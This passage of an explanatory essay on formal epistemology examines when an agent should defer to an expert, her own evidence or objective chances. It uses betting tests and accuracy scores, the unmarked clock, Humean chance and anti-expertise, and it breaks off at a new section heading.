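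Alice expects a Brier score of 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875 for Bob and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for Carol. Lower scores are better, so Bob's expected score is better than Carol's. On the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the credence given to the truth, she expects about 0.56 for Bob and 0.55 for Carol, so Carol's is slightly better.

Bets on whether the team won show why. If a ticket pays 1 for a win and costs 0.6, Bob buys half the time, for an expected gain of 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.6) = 0.075, while Carol buys only when she is certain of a win, for an expected gain of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. At a price of 0.9, Bob never buys, and Carol's expected gain is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Bob is the better adviser at middle prices and Carol at extreme ones, where the logarithmic score puts most of its weight.

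In other cases the choice of score makes no difference. Levinstein adds that if Carol's credence were 0.8 or 0.2 and Bob's were 0.6 or 0.4, Alice would expect Carol to be more accurate on every strictly proper score.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, proposed a graph called a Murphy diagram for telling the two situations apart. It plots each forecaster's average loss at every price. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well on every score. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the score. With real data, checking a finite number of prices is enough. They used a Murphy diagram to compare two methods of forecasting wind speed at a wind energy centre.

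We can make the same comparison between an expert and the agent. Dorst and colleagues give this example, to which we can add some tickets:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's credences in states 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expert's credences in state 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Agent's credences in every state | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agent expects the expert to have at least as good a Brier score on every proposition:

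| Proposition | Her expected score for herself | Her expected score for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 is actual | 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24 | 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.165 |
| State 2 is actual | 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.09, since the credences are the same |
| State 3 is actual | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |

But suppose a ticket on state 1 costs 0.85. The agent declines it. The expert buys it in states 1 and 2, so delegating has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.85 = −0.025.

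This expert knows something useful but overreacts to it. In states 1 and 2 the expert has ruled out state 3. If the agent ruled it out too, her credence in state 1 would rise to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, but the expert's is 0.9. At prices between 0.4 and 0.8, the expert buys bets that the agent would miss, which improves the expert's Brier score by 0.08. Between 0.8 and 0.9 the expert pays too much, which worsens the score by only 0.005. The net improvement is 0.075, from the agent's 0.24 to the expert's 0.165. To favour the agent, a score would have to weight prices between 0.8 and 0.9 more than 16 times as heavily as those between 0.4 and 0.8.

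We could try to keep squared error as the test by applying it to estimates of every quantity. This expert would then fail. Consider a claim that pays 1 in state 1, nothing in state 2 and 0.8 in state 3. The agent estimates it at 0.8, for an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.08. The expert estimates it at 0.9 in states 1 and 2 and at 0.8 in state 3, for an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.085.

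A second example, which Dorst and colleagues credit to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, gets past even this stricter test.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's credences in state 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expert's credences in state 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert's credences in state 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent's credences in every state | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

To check every quantity at once, we can take an arbitrary quantity and subtract its value in state 1 from its value in each state. This shifts the estimates and the truth by the same amount, so the errors don't change. The quantity is now 0 in state 1, y in state 2 and z in state 3.

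The expert is exactly right in states 2 and 3. In state 1 the expert's estimate is 0.2(y + z), so the expert's expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.04(y + z)² = 0.032(y + z)². The agent's expected squared error is 0.1y² + 0.1z² − 0.01(y + z)², which is at least 0.04(y + z)² because y² + z² is at least half of (y + z)². The expert therefore has a lower expected squared error on every quantity that isn't the same in all three states.

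A ticket costs 0.3 and pays 1 if state 2 or state 3 is actual. The expert's credence that it will pay is 0.4 in state 1 and 1 in the other states, so the expert always buys. The agent's credence is 0.2, so she expects to lose 0.1 by delegating and would rather decline the ticket.

The agent satisfies New Reflection towards this expert but not towards the overconfident one. Dorst and colleagues looked for an agent who violates New Reflection while expecting each of the expert's estimates to have a smaller squared error than her own, but found none. So the stricter test may guarantee New Reflection, but it does not guarantee even Simple Trust.

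### What one bet or one score can establish

The two tests are equivalent, so if the agent would rather place even one bet herself, there is also some quantity and some reasonable score on which she doesn't expect the expert to be more accurate. But that score need not be a familiar one. Suppose her credence in a is 0.4, and the expert's is 0.9 if a is true and 0.6 if it is false. On an even bet she would back b, which is worth 0.2 to her, while the expert would back a in both states, which is worth −0.2 to her. Yet she expects the expert to have the better Brier score for a, at 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.22 against her own 0.24.

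If she is *certain* that the expert will lose the even bet, the expert's credence in a must be below 0.5 whenever a is true and above 0.5 whenever a is false. She therefore expects her own credence in a, whatever it is, to be at least as accurate as the expert's on every strictly proper score. This doesn't show that she is closer to the truth in every state, as the agent at 0.9 illustrates. It also concerns only a, and the expert may be excellent on other questions.

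Suppose the agent expects her own estimate of some quantity to be more accurate than the expert's on at least one strictly proper score. Such a score adds up the results of choosing whether to buy a claim on that quantity at different prices, so there must be a price at which she would rather decide for herself. She therefore doesn't defer to the expert. But we can't tell from the score alone which price it is, and on the bet she actually faces she may be indifferent or even prefer to delegate.

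## When the expert is your own evidence or the objective chances

You can reasonably refuse to defer to a particular person, but it is much harder to see how you could refuse to defer to your own evidence or to the objective chances. Yet both can be modest, and there are well-known examples in which following either one seems to mean taking a losing bet.

### The unmarked clock

Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, and Elga adapted the philosopher Timothy Williamson's clock example to questions about rational credence. The clock has no markings and only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. You glance at it from a few feet away. If the hand is at minute 20, you can tell that it isn't at 10 or 30, but you can't tell 20 from 19 or 21.

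For simplicity, suppose that a glance always supports credence 1/3 in the true minute and 1/3 in each of its neighbours. There are sixty states, one for each minute, and "the expert" is whatever credences your glance supports.

| Minute | Minutes with credence 1/3 | Supported credence that the minute is even |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18, 19, 20 | 2/3 |
| 20 | 19, 20, 21 | 1/3 |
| 21 | 20, 21, 22 | 2/3 |

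Both neighbours of an odd minute are even, so the glance supports credence 2/3 in "the minute is even" exactly when the minute is odd.

Someone who hasn't looked yet and thinks all sixty minutes equally likely has credence 1/2 that the minute is even. If she has to bet at even odds on whether it is, acting on the glance will lose her 1 for certain, while picking a side now has an expected value of 0. She also knows that the credence the glance supports will have a Brier score of 4/9, worse than her own 1/4. So the glance fails both tests, as the two-state anti-expert did. New Reflection holds here too, because learning which credences the glance supports would tell her the exact minute.

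The glance is still very useful for other decisions. If she can win a prize by naming a minute within one of the truth, she is sure to win after looking, but has only a 3 in 60 chance if she guesses without looking.

Suppose she has looked and the hand is at 20. She is 2/3 confident that the minute is odd, that is, that the hand is at 19 or 21. But if it is at 19 or 21, her glance supports a credence of only 1/3 in "odd". So she thinks her confidence is probably too high and certainly not too low. Elga compares a similar state of mind with that of Pangloss, who is 99% confident that some peace talks will succeed, although he knows he is often overconfident about good outcomes and never underconfident. Pangloss is unreasonable. If he learned that the rational credence was 66%, he should lower his own to about that.

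Elga thinks the clock viewer is different, because learning that the rational credence in "odd" is only 1/3 would prove to her that the minute is odd. He concludes that nothing is wrong with her opinions. This explains why New Reflection permits them, but she would still have done better to bet before looking.

### Declining to look

If looking will make her lose, she could decline to look. This goes against Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected value, but Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false.

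Good's proof doesn't cover the clock because the clock lacks two features of the village fair. At the fair, the two possible forecasts divided the states into groups that didn't overlap, and the organiser's credence in rain after each forecast was her earlier credence in rain given that forecast. The glances at the clock overlap, since those centred on 19, 20 and 21 all leave minute 20 open. The viewer has the glance centred on 20 only if the hand is at 20, so her earlier credence in "even", given that she will have this glance, is 1. After the glance, her credence in "even" is 1/3. The proof requires these two credences to be equal. Dorst points out that Good's assumptions rule out modesty altogether.

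Ahmed and Salow would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. On their view, looking is rational if and only if it is a way to do this. In the parity bet, the viewer wants to bet on "even" if the minute is even and on "odd" if it is odd, but a glance makes her do the opposite.

Declining to look at the clock saves her money, but people who have already seen it can't decline that evidence, and they still have to decide what to think. Dorst applies the pragmatic test to your present evidence as well as to evidence you might gather, because if you can be unsure what your present evidence supports, you can ask whether you would want to act on whatever it supports.

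### Believing one thing and thinking the evidence supports another

Another response is to say that both of the viewer's opinions are rational. She is fairly confident that the minute is odd and fairly confident that her evidence supports its being even. Christensen calls this response the split-level strategy. Critics call her state of mind akratic, by analogy with people who act against their own better judgement.

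Christensen argues against a general split by imagining that you are flying a plane alone. You calculate that you have enough fuel to reach an airstrip 50 miles beyond your original destination. Then you notice that the altimeter reads 10,825 feet, high enough for a lack of oxygen to impair your reasoning without your feeling any different. The altitude isn't evidence about how much fuel you have, but Christensen thinks you would be "grossly irrational" to rely on your calculation as before. So doubts about what your evidence supports should at least sometimes change what you believe.

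Sophie Horowitz defends a position in between. In *Evidence as a guide to truth* (2014), she argues that believing what your evidence supports is your best bet if you want to know what the world is like, though she doesn't think this holds on every question. *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?* describes her as holding that akratic states are irrational in most cases and rationally required in a few.

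Her example of the exception is a dartboard on which darts can land only at the points of a grid. You see a dart land, but you can't tell the point it hit from the four points directly above, below, left and right of it. Suppose the dart is at the central point, and your evidence supports credence 0.2 in each of the five. You should then be 0.8 confident that the dart is at one of the four surrounding points. But if it is at one of those, your evidence supports only 0.2 credence that it is at one of the four. So you should be 0.8 confident that the dart is at one of the four, and also 0.8 confident that your evidence supports only 0.2 credence in that claim.

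We can turn this into a sure loss by colouring the points alternately black and white, like a chessboard. Each point's four neighbours then have the opposite colour, so wherever the dart lands (ignoring the edges of the board), your evidence supports credence 0.8 in the wrong colour, which is worse than the 2/3 in the clock case.

Horowitz contrasts this with a sleepy detective who concludes that a suspect, Lucy, is the thief. His partner then tells him that his late-night reasoning about what the evidence supports is usually wrong. He would be irrational to stay confident that Lucy did it while thinking that his evidence probably doesn't support this. The difference is that he expects the evidence about the theft to point towards the culprit, whoever that is. Horowitz calls such evidence truth-guiding and the evidence about the four surrounding points falsity-guiding.

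This distinction gives plausible verdicts on both cases and explains why akrasia usually seems so odd. Christensen later argued in *Epistemic Akrasia* that akratic beliefs can be rational too. But anyone who accepts falsity-guiding evidence must also accept that, on some questions, you should expect following your evidence to make your bets worse and your beliefs less accurate. They can say that you ought to believe what your evidence supports, but not that you should defer to it in the sense of either test.

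### Denying that rational credences can have this structure

Dorst thinks this is too much to accept, and that no evidence can make opinions like the clock viewer's rational. One argument for this comes from disagreement. Suppose you and a colleague have the same evidence about which of two spoons is longer. You are confident it is the top one, and your colleague isn't. Dorst argues that this should make you less confident. That requires you to be unsure whether you have judged the evidence correctly, since otherwise you would dismiss your colleague's opinion as a mistake. It also requires you to become less confident when you come to think that the evidence doesn't support your confidence.

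The clock viewer meets the first requirement but not the second. Suppose the hand is at 20 and she is 2/3 confident that the minute is odd, while a companion who shares her evidence is only 1/3 confident. If she became sure that the evidence supported her companion's lower confidence, she would have to raise her own and conclude that the minute is odd.

Dorst argues more broadly that a theory of rationality should be able to explain why anyone should conform to their evidence. It can't do so if you can know in advance that conforming will lose you money and make you less accurate, even though nobody penalizes you for it.

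One objection is that someone could arrange for evidence to be misleading and then tell you about it. Dorst imagines God ensuring that you are rational to be confident of some claim exactly when it is false, and then announcing this. He replies that the announcement is new evidence. The opinions that were rational before you heard it were misleading, but it doesn't follow that the opinions that are rational afterwards are misleading too.

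One could reply similarly about the clock. Christensen imagines giving the viewer a chart of the rational credences for each position of the hand, and considers the possibility that the chart is correct only while she doesn't know its contents. If so, she could not use it to work out that she is about to lose. But this reply is incomplete without an account of which credences *would* be rational for someone who knew all about her own eyesight.

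McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that Christensen and Elga overlook that ideal agents are subject only to random error, never to systematic error. A small change to the example shows how much the kind of error can matter. Suppose the hand *appears* to be at the true minute or at either neighbour, each with probability 1/3, and the viewer knows how it appears. If it appears to be at 20, she should again have credence 1/3 in each of 19, 20 and 21. But she will now judge correctly whether the minute is odd or even two times out of three, so looking before an even bet has an expected value of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The difference is that her credences now depend on an appearance she knows about instead of directly on the hand's position.

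Followers of Williamson will deny that evidence always consists of appearances like this. As Elga explains, Williamson's arguments imply that you can be rationally uncertain what your evidence is. Much of the disagreement over the clock is about whether such uncertainty can be rational.

Others doubt that New Reflection is right even as a minimum requirement. Lasonen-Aarnio objects to the limits it puts on the situations people can be in, and also objects that principles of this kind seem bound to take some kinds of uncertainty about rationality seriously and not others. In the clock example, for instance, the viewer is unsure which credences her glance supports, but she is certain how each position of the hand determines them and how a rational person would revise those credences on learning that they were the supported ones. It isn't obvious why a person with fallible judgement should be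 unsure only about which credences her glance supports.

### More weight on the true minute

The trouble may seem to come from giving the true minute too little credence. Suppose the glance supports credence w in the true minute and divides the rest equally between its neighbours. Both neighbours have the opposite parity, so the glance supports credence w in the true answer to "odd or even?" If w is above 1/2, acting on the glance wins the parity bet every time, and if w is exactly 1/2, the glance favours neither side.

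At w = 1/2, someone who starts with equal credence in every minute even satisfies Simple Trust for every proposition about the hand. This is because, for any such proposition q, the supported credence in q is at least 1/2 at the minutes where q is true and at most 1/2 at all the others.

- If she learns that it is at least some number above 1/2, she becomes certain of q.
- If she learns that it is at least 1/2, the minutes left are the q-minutes and any single minutes that lie between two of them. There can't be more of these gaps than q-minutes, so her credence in q is at least 1/2.
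- If she learns that it is at least 1/4, the minutes left are the q-minutes and their neighbours. Each q-minute has only two neighbours, so her credence in q is at least 1/3.

Levinstein's theorem therefore implies that she expects the supported credences to be at least as accurate as her own about every such proposition. But she should still not rely on the glance to decide whether to take a bet that gains 3 at minutes 19 and 21, loses 9 at 18 and 22, and loses 1 at every other minute, including 20.

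| Position of the hand | Value of the bet by the supported credences | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ¼ × 3 − ½ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1 | Take it |
| 19 or 21 | −¼ × 9 + ½ × 3 − ¼ × 1 = −1 | Decline |
| 18 or 22 | −¼ × 1 − ½ × 9 + ¼ × 3 = −4 | Decline |
| 17 or 23 | −¼ × 1 − ½ × 1 − ¼ × 9 = −3 | Decline |
| Anywhere else | −1 | Decline |

Anyone who acts on the glance will take this bet only when the hand is at 20, where it loses 1. Like the bet in Husic and Fitelson's example, it shows that an expert can choose wrongly even though the agent trusts the expert on every proposition in the model.

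Raising w further doesn't help unless w reaches 1. At w = 0.9, we can raise the gain from 3 to 10 and the loss from 9 to 200. On the evidence from the glance, the bet's expected value is then 0.1 if the hand is at 20 and −1.05 if it is at 19 or 21, so the evidence again favours the bet only where the bet loses.

The remaining problem is that this clock violates a condition Dorst calls positive access, which says that if your evidence warrants being certain of something, it also warrants being certain that your evidence warrants that certainty. With the hand at 20, the viewer should be certain that it isn't at 18. But she leaves open that it is at 19, and if it were, she should not be certain that it isn't at 18. So the large loss at 18 doesn't affect her estimate of the bet's value when the hand is at 20, but when the hand is at 19 it lowers her estimate enough to make the bet look bad.

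The averaging condition from Dorst and colleagues shows why no weight below 1 can work. It requires the credences supported at 20 to be an average of certainty in 20 and the credences supported at 19 and 21. Any average that included the credences supported at 19 or 21 would give some credence to 18 or 22, but the credences supported at 20 give none to either.

A glance that never rules out any minute can pass. Suppose it supports credence 1/3 in the true minute, 1/6 in each neighbour, 1/12 in each of the next two, and so on, halving each time. (On a sixty-minute dial the halving runs round from both sides, which changes these figures negligibly.) When the hand is at 20, the credences are then an average that gives weight 1/5 to certainty in 20 and weight 2/5 to the credences at each of 19 and 21. For example, the credence in 21 is 2/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/12 = 1/6, which matches the figure for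 a neighbour. So someone who starts with equal credence in every minute should be willing to base every decision about the hand on the credences this glance supports.

The true minute gets a credence of only 1/3, as in the original clock, but the true answer to "odd or even?" now gets 5/9. The drawback of this repair is that the viewer can never be certain that the hand isn't on the opposite side of the dial, although her credence that it is exactly opposite is below one in a billion. Defenders of Williamson's clock can reply that a person with normal eyesight sees that the hand isn't there. Dorst recognises that many philosophers will want to reject positive access, but thinks they would then have to give up the idea that evidence is a guide.

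### Chances that might have been different

The chances of events are supposed to be a guide too. On Humean views, chances depend on the overall pattern of events, including later ones. The chance that an atom of some element decays within a year, for instance, depends on how many such atoms actually decay and when. Those chances allow a small chance that far more atoms will decay from now on than we would expect from the present half-life. If that happened, the overall pattern would fit a shorter half-life, so the present chances would have been different. David Lewis called such a future "undermining".

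Lewis's original principle connecting credence with chance amounts to Reflection with the chances as the expert. Undermining futures create a problem for it. Suppose you learn what the chances are. By the principle, your credence in an undermining future should equal its chance, which is positive. But that future is inconsistent with what you have learned, so your credence in it should be 0. *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* quotes Lewis's own statement of this contradiction.

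In 1994 Lewis, Ned Hall and Michael Thau responded with the New Principle, which says that when you learn the chances, your credences should equal those chances *conditional on* their being the chances. This is New Reflection applied to chance. It removes the contradiction because an undermining future has zero chance conditional on those being the chances.

### Two coin tosses

*Bigger, Badder Bugs* (Levinstein and Spencer 2024) uses a simple model of undermining in which the whole history of the world is two coin tosses. The tosses are independent, and the chance of heads on each toss equals the actual proportion of heads.

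| Actual result | Chance of heads | Chance of HH | Chance of HT | Chance of TH | Chance of TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HT or TH | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| TT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the coin lands heads once in two tosses, the chance of heads is 1/2, so two heads had a chance of 1/4. But if it had landed heads twice, the chance of heads would have been 1.

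An agent with credence 1/4 in each result should defer to these chances. If exactly one toss lands heads, the chances match her credences, so a decision based on them is as good by her lights as her own. If both tosses land the same way, the chances assign probability 1 to the actual result, so a decision based on them is the best one available. She therefore never expects to lose by using the chances. For example, using her own credences, she would decline a ticket that costs 0.3 and pays 1 for two heads. Using the chances, she would buy it only when it wins, for an expected gain of 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175.

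The epistemic test gives the same result. If there is exactly one head, the two sets of estimates are the same, so they are equally accurate. Otherwise, the estimates based on the chances are exactly right. Her expected Brier score for "two heads" is 0.188, compared with 0.031 for the chance. Undermining alone therefore doesn't make the chances unworthy of deference.

Other agents shouldn't defer to the chances. In this model, the New Principle requires only that an agent give equal credence to HT and TH. Someone with credence 0.4 in each of these and 0.1 in each of HH and TT satisfies it. She would buy a ticket that costs 0.6 and pays 1 if there is exactly one head, because her expected gain is 0.2. The chance of exactly one head is never above 1/2, so anyone who used the chances would decline the ticket. To pass both tests, she would also need to give HT and TH each no more credence than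 she gives HH or TT.

### Why the New Principle is too weak for chance

According to Levinstein, chance should be a good guide to the world, and the New Principle doesn't ensure this. His replacement, the Trust Principle, is strictly stronger than the New Principle but still allows chances to be modest. His theorem linking trust with expected accuracy also applies to chance.

Levinstein and Spencer illustrate the New Principle's weakness with chances that always favour whichever of two states isn't actual. The principle allows an agent to think chance behaves this way. She would then treat a low chance of getting what she wants as good news and prefer it to a high chance. They find this absurd, because Lewis held that the greater a ticket's chance of winning, the more you should be disposed to choose it.

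Dorst and colleagues concede that the correct Humean theory may rule out such reversed chances, and frequencies don't produce them in a world of two tosses. Levinstein and Spencer therefore ask whether the chances Humeans believe in would satisfy the trust principles in longer sequences, and their results are discouraging.

### Longer sequences of tosses

Three tosses are enough to make Total Trust fail. Suppose again that the chance of heads equals the actual frequency, and consider a bet that gains 5 if exactly two tosses land heads, loses 7 if all three do, and loses 1 otherwise.

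| Actual number of heads | Chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads | Value of the bet by the chances | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 8/27, 12/27, 6/27, 1/27 | 1/9 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/27, 6/27, 12/27, 8/27 | −1/9 | 5 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −7 | −7 |

Someone who used the chances would take this bet only if there was exactly one head, and would then lose 1. So anyone who gives that outcome any credence would rather decline the bet. Levinstein and Spencer prove a more general result for models where every chance function treats the tosses as independent and alike, and where swapping heads and tails throughout a sequence also swaps their chances. In these models, if any agent who leaves every sequence open totally trusts the chances, the chance of heads must be 1/2 in every sequence that contains both heads and tails.

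They also show that with more than four tosses even Simple Trust fails, provided that every possible frequency of heads is the chance of heads in at least one sequence. Their example uses six tosses and takes the chance of heads to be the actual frequency of heads. The chance of getting either two or four heads is then about 0.47 if there are actually three heads, about 0.41 if there are actually two or four, and lower still for any other number. So if you learned that this chance was at least 0.45, you would know that there were exactly three heads, and therefore not two or four.

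If the chances are the frequencies, the same thing happens with four tosses, much as it does with the clock. The chance of an odd number of heads is 1/2 if there are two heads, 15/32 if there are one or three, and 0 if there are none or four. If you learn that the chance of an odd number is at least 1/2, you should conclude that the number is even.

Humeans don't have to identify chances with frequencies. On Lewis's account, the chances come from whichever theory best combines simplicity, strength and fit with what happens. A sequence of ten heads followed by ten tails might then have no interesting chances, because the best theory could be a rule that fixes the result of every toss. But Levinstein and Spencer's results don't require chances to be strictly identical to frequencies. In a world of twenty tosses, Simple Trust fails if as few as three values from 8/20 to 12/20 are possible chances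 of heads. For very long sequences, they prove that Total Trust rules out any coin-like chance of heads other than 1/2, except where every toss lands the same way. Their main assumption is that sequences with coin-like chances don't become vanishingly rare as the number of tosses grows.

These proofs concern finite sequences with a fixed number of tosses, and Levinstein and Spencer extend only some of them to sequences of varying length. A Humean could hope that the problem will be less serious in a more realistic model, but Levinstein and Spencer expect it to get worse as models become larger and more complex. Someone who rejects Humean views can avoid the problem by holding that the chance function always assigns probability 1 to its being the true chance function, in which case an agent can obey Reflection.

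Even Total Trust may be too weak a requirement for chance, as Levinstein and Spencer acknowledge. Scientists routinely set their credence in an event equal to their estimate of its chance. In the two-toss model, the agent with credence 1/4 in each result estimates the chance of two heads at 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8, although her credence in two heads is 1/4. No agent who leaves a mixed result open can make these two numbers agree. Levinstein and Spencer's argument is aimed at Humeans who have given up Reflection for the weaker New Principle but still want the chances to be a good guide to betting.

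## Whether you can be the one known to take the losing bet

In refusing to let a hopeless expert place her bet, the agent assumes that she would do better herself. Dorst and colleagues say that she can't think she is bound to take the wrong bet, whatever she thinks of her own opinions. This is easy to prove for an agent whose credences are fixed and known to her. But some people seem to have excellent evidence that they will lose.

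### One side of an even bet is always worth taking

Let p be the agent's credence in a. A bet of 1 at even odds on a has an expected value to her of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the same bet on b has an expected value of 1 − 2p. These add up to zero, so they can't both be negative. She takes the side with the higher value, so she expects at least 0. She therefore can't be certain of losing, because then she would expect −1. The same proof works for any two bets that are exact opposites, whatever the stakes.

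The proof assumes that she knows which side she will take, so Dorst and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading π as "your opinions, whatever they are", which could refer to different credences in different states.

Suppose the agent doesn't know her own credences, and they match those of the expert who always loses, giving only 0.2 to whichever state is actual. Like Sybil, she finds one side of the bet attractive but is certain that the policy "bet on whichever side I find more likely" will lose. So she can think she is bound to take the wrong bet. For her, deciding for herself is another case of handing the decision to an expert whose opinions she doesn't know.

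*Decision Theory Without Luminosity* points out that people are uncertain about their own credences. The pragmatic test avoids this problem by comparing the expert with an agent who is certain of their own credences.

### Believing that you are always wrong

Egan and Elga argue that it is never rational to believe that you are an anti-expert. They also prove limits on how mistaken you can reasonably think you are about a subject. A simple limit of this kind follows from the proof above. If you always give the answer you find more likely, your credence in each answer is at least 0.5, so your credence that *all* your answers are wrong can't be above 0.5. If your credence in each answer is 0.9, you expect a tenth of them to be wrong, so your credence that at least half are wrong can't be above 0.2.

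These limits leave a lot of doubt. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) imagines an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. You should be 60% confident of heads on each toss, but if you bet on heads every time, you have a 40% chance of losing all ten bets.

Now suppose Nora is learning to tell male chicks from female ones and has been wrong about all 200 so far. The next one looks male to her. Given her record, she is 0.95 confident that her judgement is wrong again.

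If the record is of her first impressions, she can reverse them. Her credence that the chick is male should be 0.05, and an even bet on "female" is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 to her. She can believe that her impressions are always wrong because she no longer shares them.

But suppose the 200 mistakes were in her final opinions, which she formed after taking everything into account, including her record. Once her credence in "male" falls to 0.05, her final opinion is "female". Given her record, that opinion is probably wrong, so her credence in "male" should rise to 0.95, which makes her final opinion "male" again. She can stop switching only by having no opinion. Egan and Elga likewise hold that suspending judgement is the only stable response to learning that you tend to go wrong in this way.

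Sometimes even suspending judgement doesn't help. Raleigh, in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, discusses a device imagined by the philosopher Earl Conee. People who wear it believe that their brains are in a certain state S if and only if their brains are *not* in S. A neurologist has watched the device work many times and now puts it on. If she believes that her brain is in S, it isn't, and if she disbelieves this or suspends judgement, it is.

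Suppose the device works 95% of the time and treats any credence above 0.5 as belief. The chance that her brain is in S is then 0.05 if her credence is above 0.5, and 0.95 otherwise. No credence matches the resulting chance, so if she knows her own credence, she always has a reason to change it. If the device were more gradual, so that a credence of x made the chance 1 − x, a credence of 0.5 would match the chance and she would have no such reason to change it. An even bet on either side would then have an expected value of 0.

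Conee thinks the neurologist may suspend judgement. She would then know that she doesn't believe her brain is in S, and that if she doesn't believe it, it is true. Conee allows her not to draw the obvious conclusion that her brain is in S. The philosopher Roy Sorensen objects that this sets the standard of rationality too low. He thinks she should refuse to believe that the device works on her, however strong the evidence. He compares the claim that it works on her with "It's raining and I don't believe that it's raining", which can be true but which nobody can rationally believe. He does let her become more confident that she is an anti-expert, as long as she stops short of believing it.

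Sorensen's solution requires some evidence to reject. Raleigh replies that you can sometimes deduce that you are in this position without any evidence. Raleigh's example is the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where the state includes believing that very thought. If you believe it, you are in that state, so your belief is false. If you don't believe it, you aren't in the state that believing it would have put you in, so what you would have believed is true.

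Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, disagrees with Egan and Elga about real people, and describes cases in which people become more rational by believing that they are anti-experts. The proof about even bets doesn't rule this out, since it covers only people who have coherent credences and know their own credences. If Nora can't stop a chick from looking male to her, and doesn't know how much this affects her final opinion, she would do well to conclude that she is always wrong about chicks and let someone else sort them.

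### Hearing in advance that you will lose

Even someone with coherent opinions might learn that she will lose a bet. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) imagines Mary, who bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is convinced that the Yankees will win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees gains 1 if they win and loses 2 if they don't. A bet on the Red Sox gains 2 if they win and loses 1 if they don't. Before each bet, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the games tells her whether she will win or lose it.

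Mary follows evidential decision theory, which values an option by the outcomes you should expect given that you choose it. If she hears that she will lose, a bet on the Yankees is worth −2 to her and a bet on the Red Sox −1. If she hears that she will win, the Yankees bet is worth 1 and the Red Sox bet 2. So she always bets on the Red Sox.

Causal decision theory values an option by what it would bring about, using your credences about things your choice can't affect, such as who wins the game. On this theory, a bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −0.7, whatever the predictor says. Someone who follows the theory therefore always bets on the Yankees.

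| | Result after "you will win" | Result after "you will lose" | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 1 (90% of games) | −2 (10% of games) | 0.7 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 2 (10% of games) | −1 (90% of games) | −0.7 |

The two bets are exact opposites, so their values should add up to zero, and on the causal calculation they do. But after hearing that she will lose, Mary gives both a negative value, because she uses different credences for each bet. If she bets on the Yankees and loses, the Red Sox must win, and if she bets on the Red Sox and loses, the Yankees must win. The proof assumed that she would use the same credences for both.

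Arntzenius assumes that the causal bettor has no credences about which bet he will make. If the bettor does have them, he faces a problem like Nora's. If he hears that he will lose and is sure that he will bet on the Yankees, he should be sure that the Red Sox will win, which is a reason to switch. But if he becomes sure that he will switch, he should expect the Yankees to win. For cases like this, Arntzenius proposes that a rational person should end up with credences about his own choice that give him no reason to change them.

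Here, that means a credence of 1/3 that he will bet on the Yankees. Since he is sure to lose, his credence that the Red Sox will win is also 1/3. A bet on the Yankees is then worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0, and so is a bet on the Red Sox. Neither value is negative, as the proof requires, but he is certain to lose. So the proof rules out certain loss only if the agent's choice gives no evidence about which side will win.

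Suppose that, in the even bet with the expert who always loses, a perfect predictor tells the agent that she will also lose if she places the bet herself. On the evidential theory, betting on a, betting on b and delegating are all worth −1, so she no longer has any reason to decide for herself. On the causal theory, if she thinks she is equally likely to pick either side, her credence in a is still 0.5, so each bet is worth 0 to her and she still prefers not to delegate.

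Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, argue that the baseball case is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's account of when someone can coherently believe that effects come before their causes. They also argue that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong set of bets.

The table shows that after either announcement, people who bet on the Red Sox do better on average than people who bet on the Yankees. The Yankees bettors do better overall only because they hear good news nine times as often, so the comparison depends on which average we use. In a later book, Ahmed argues that we should judge a choice by what the person can foresee from the evidence she has when choosing, which here includes the announcement.

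*Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post about Ahmed's book, replies that this way of averaging already assumes evidential decision theory. But it concedes that the causal alternative, which compares only people for whom everything outside their control is the same, has no neutral justification either. This seems right, so the average winnings can't settle which theory the agent should use.

### Questions that capable people get wrong

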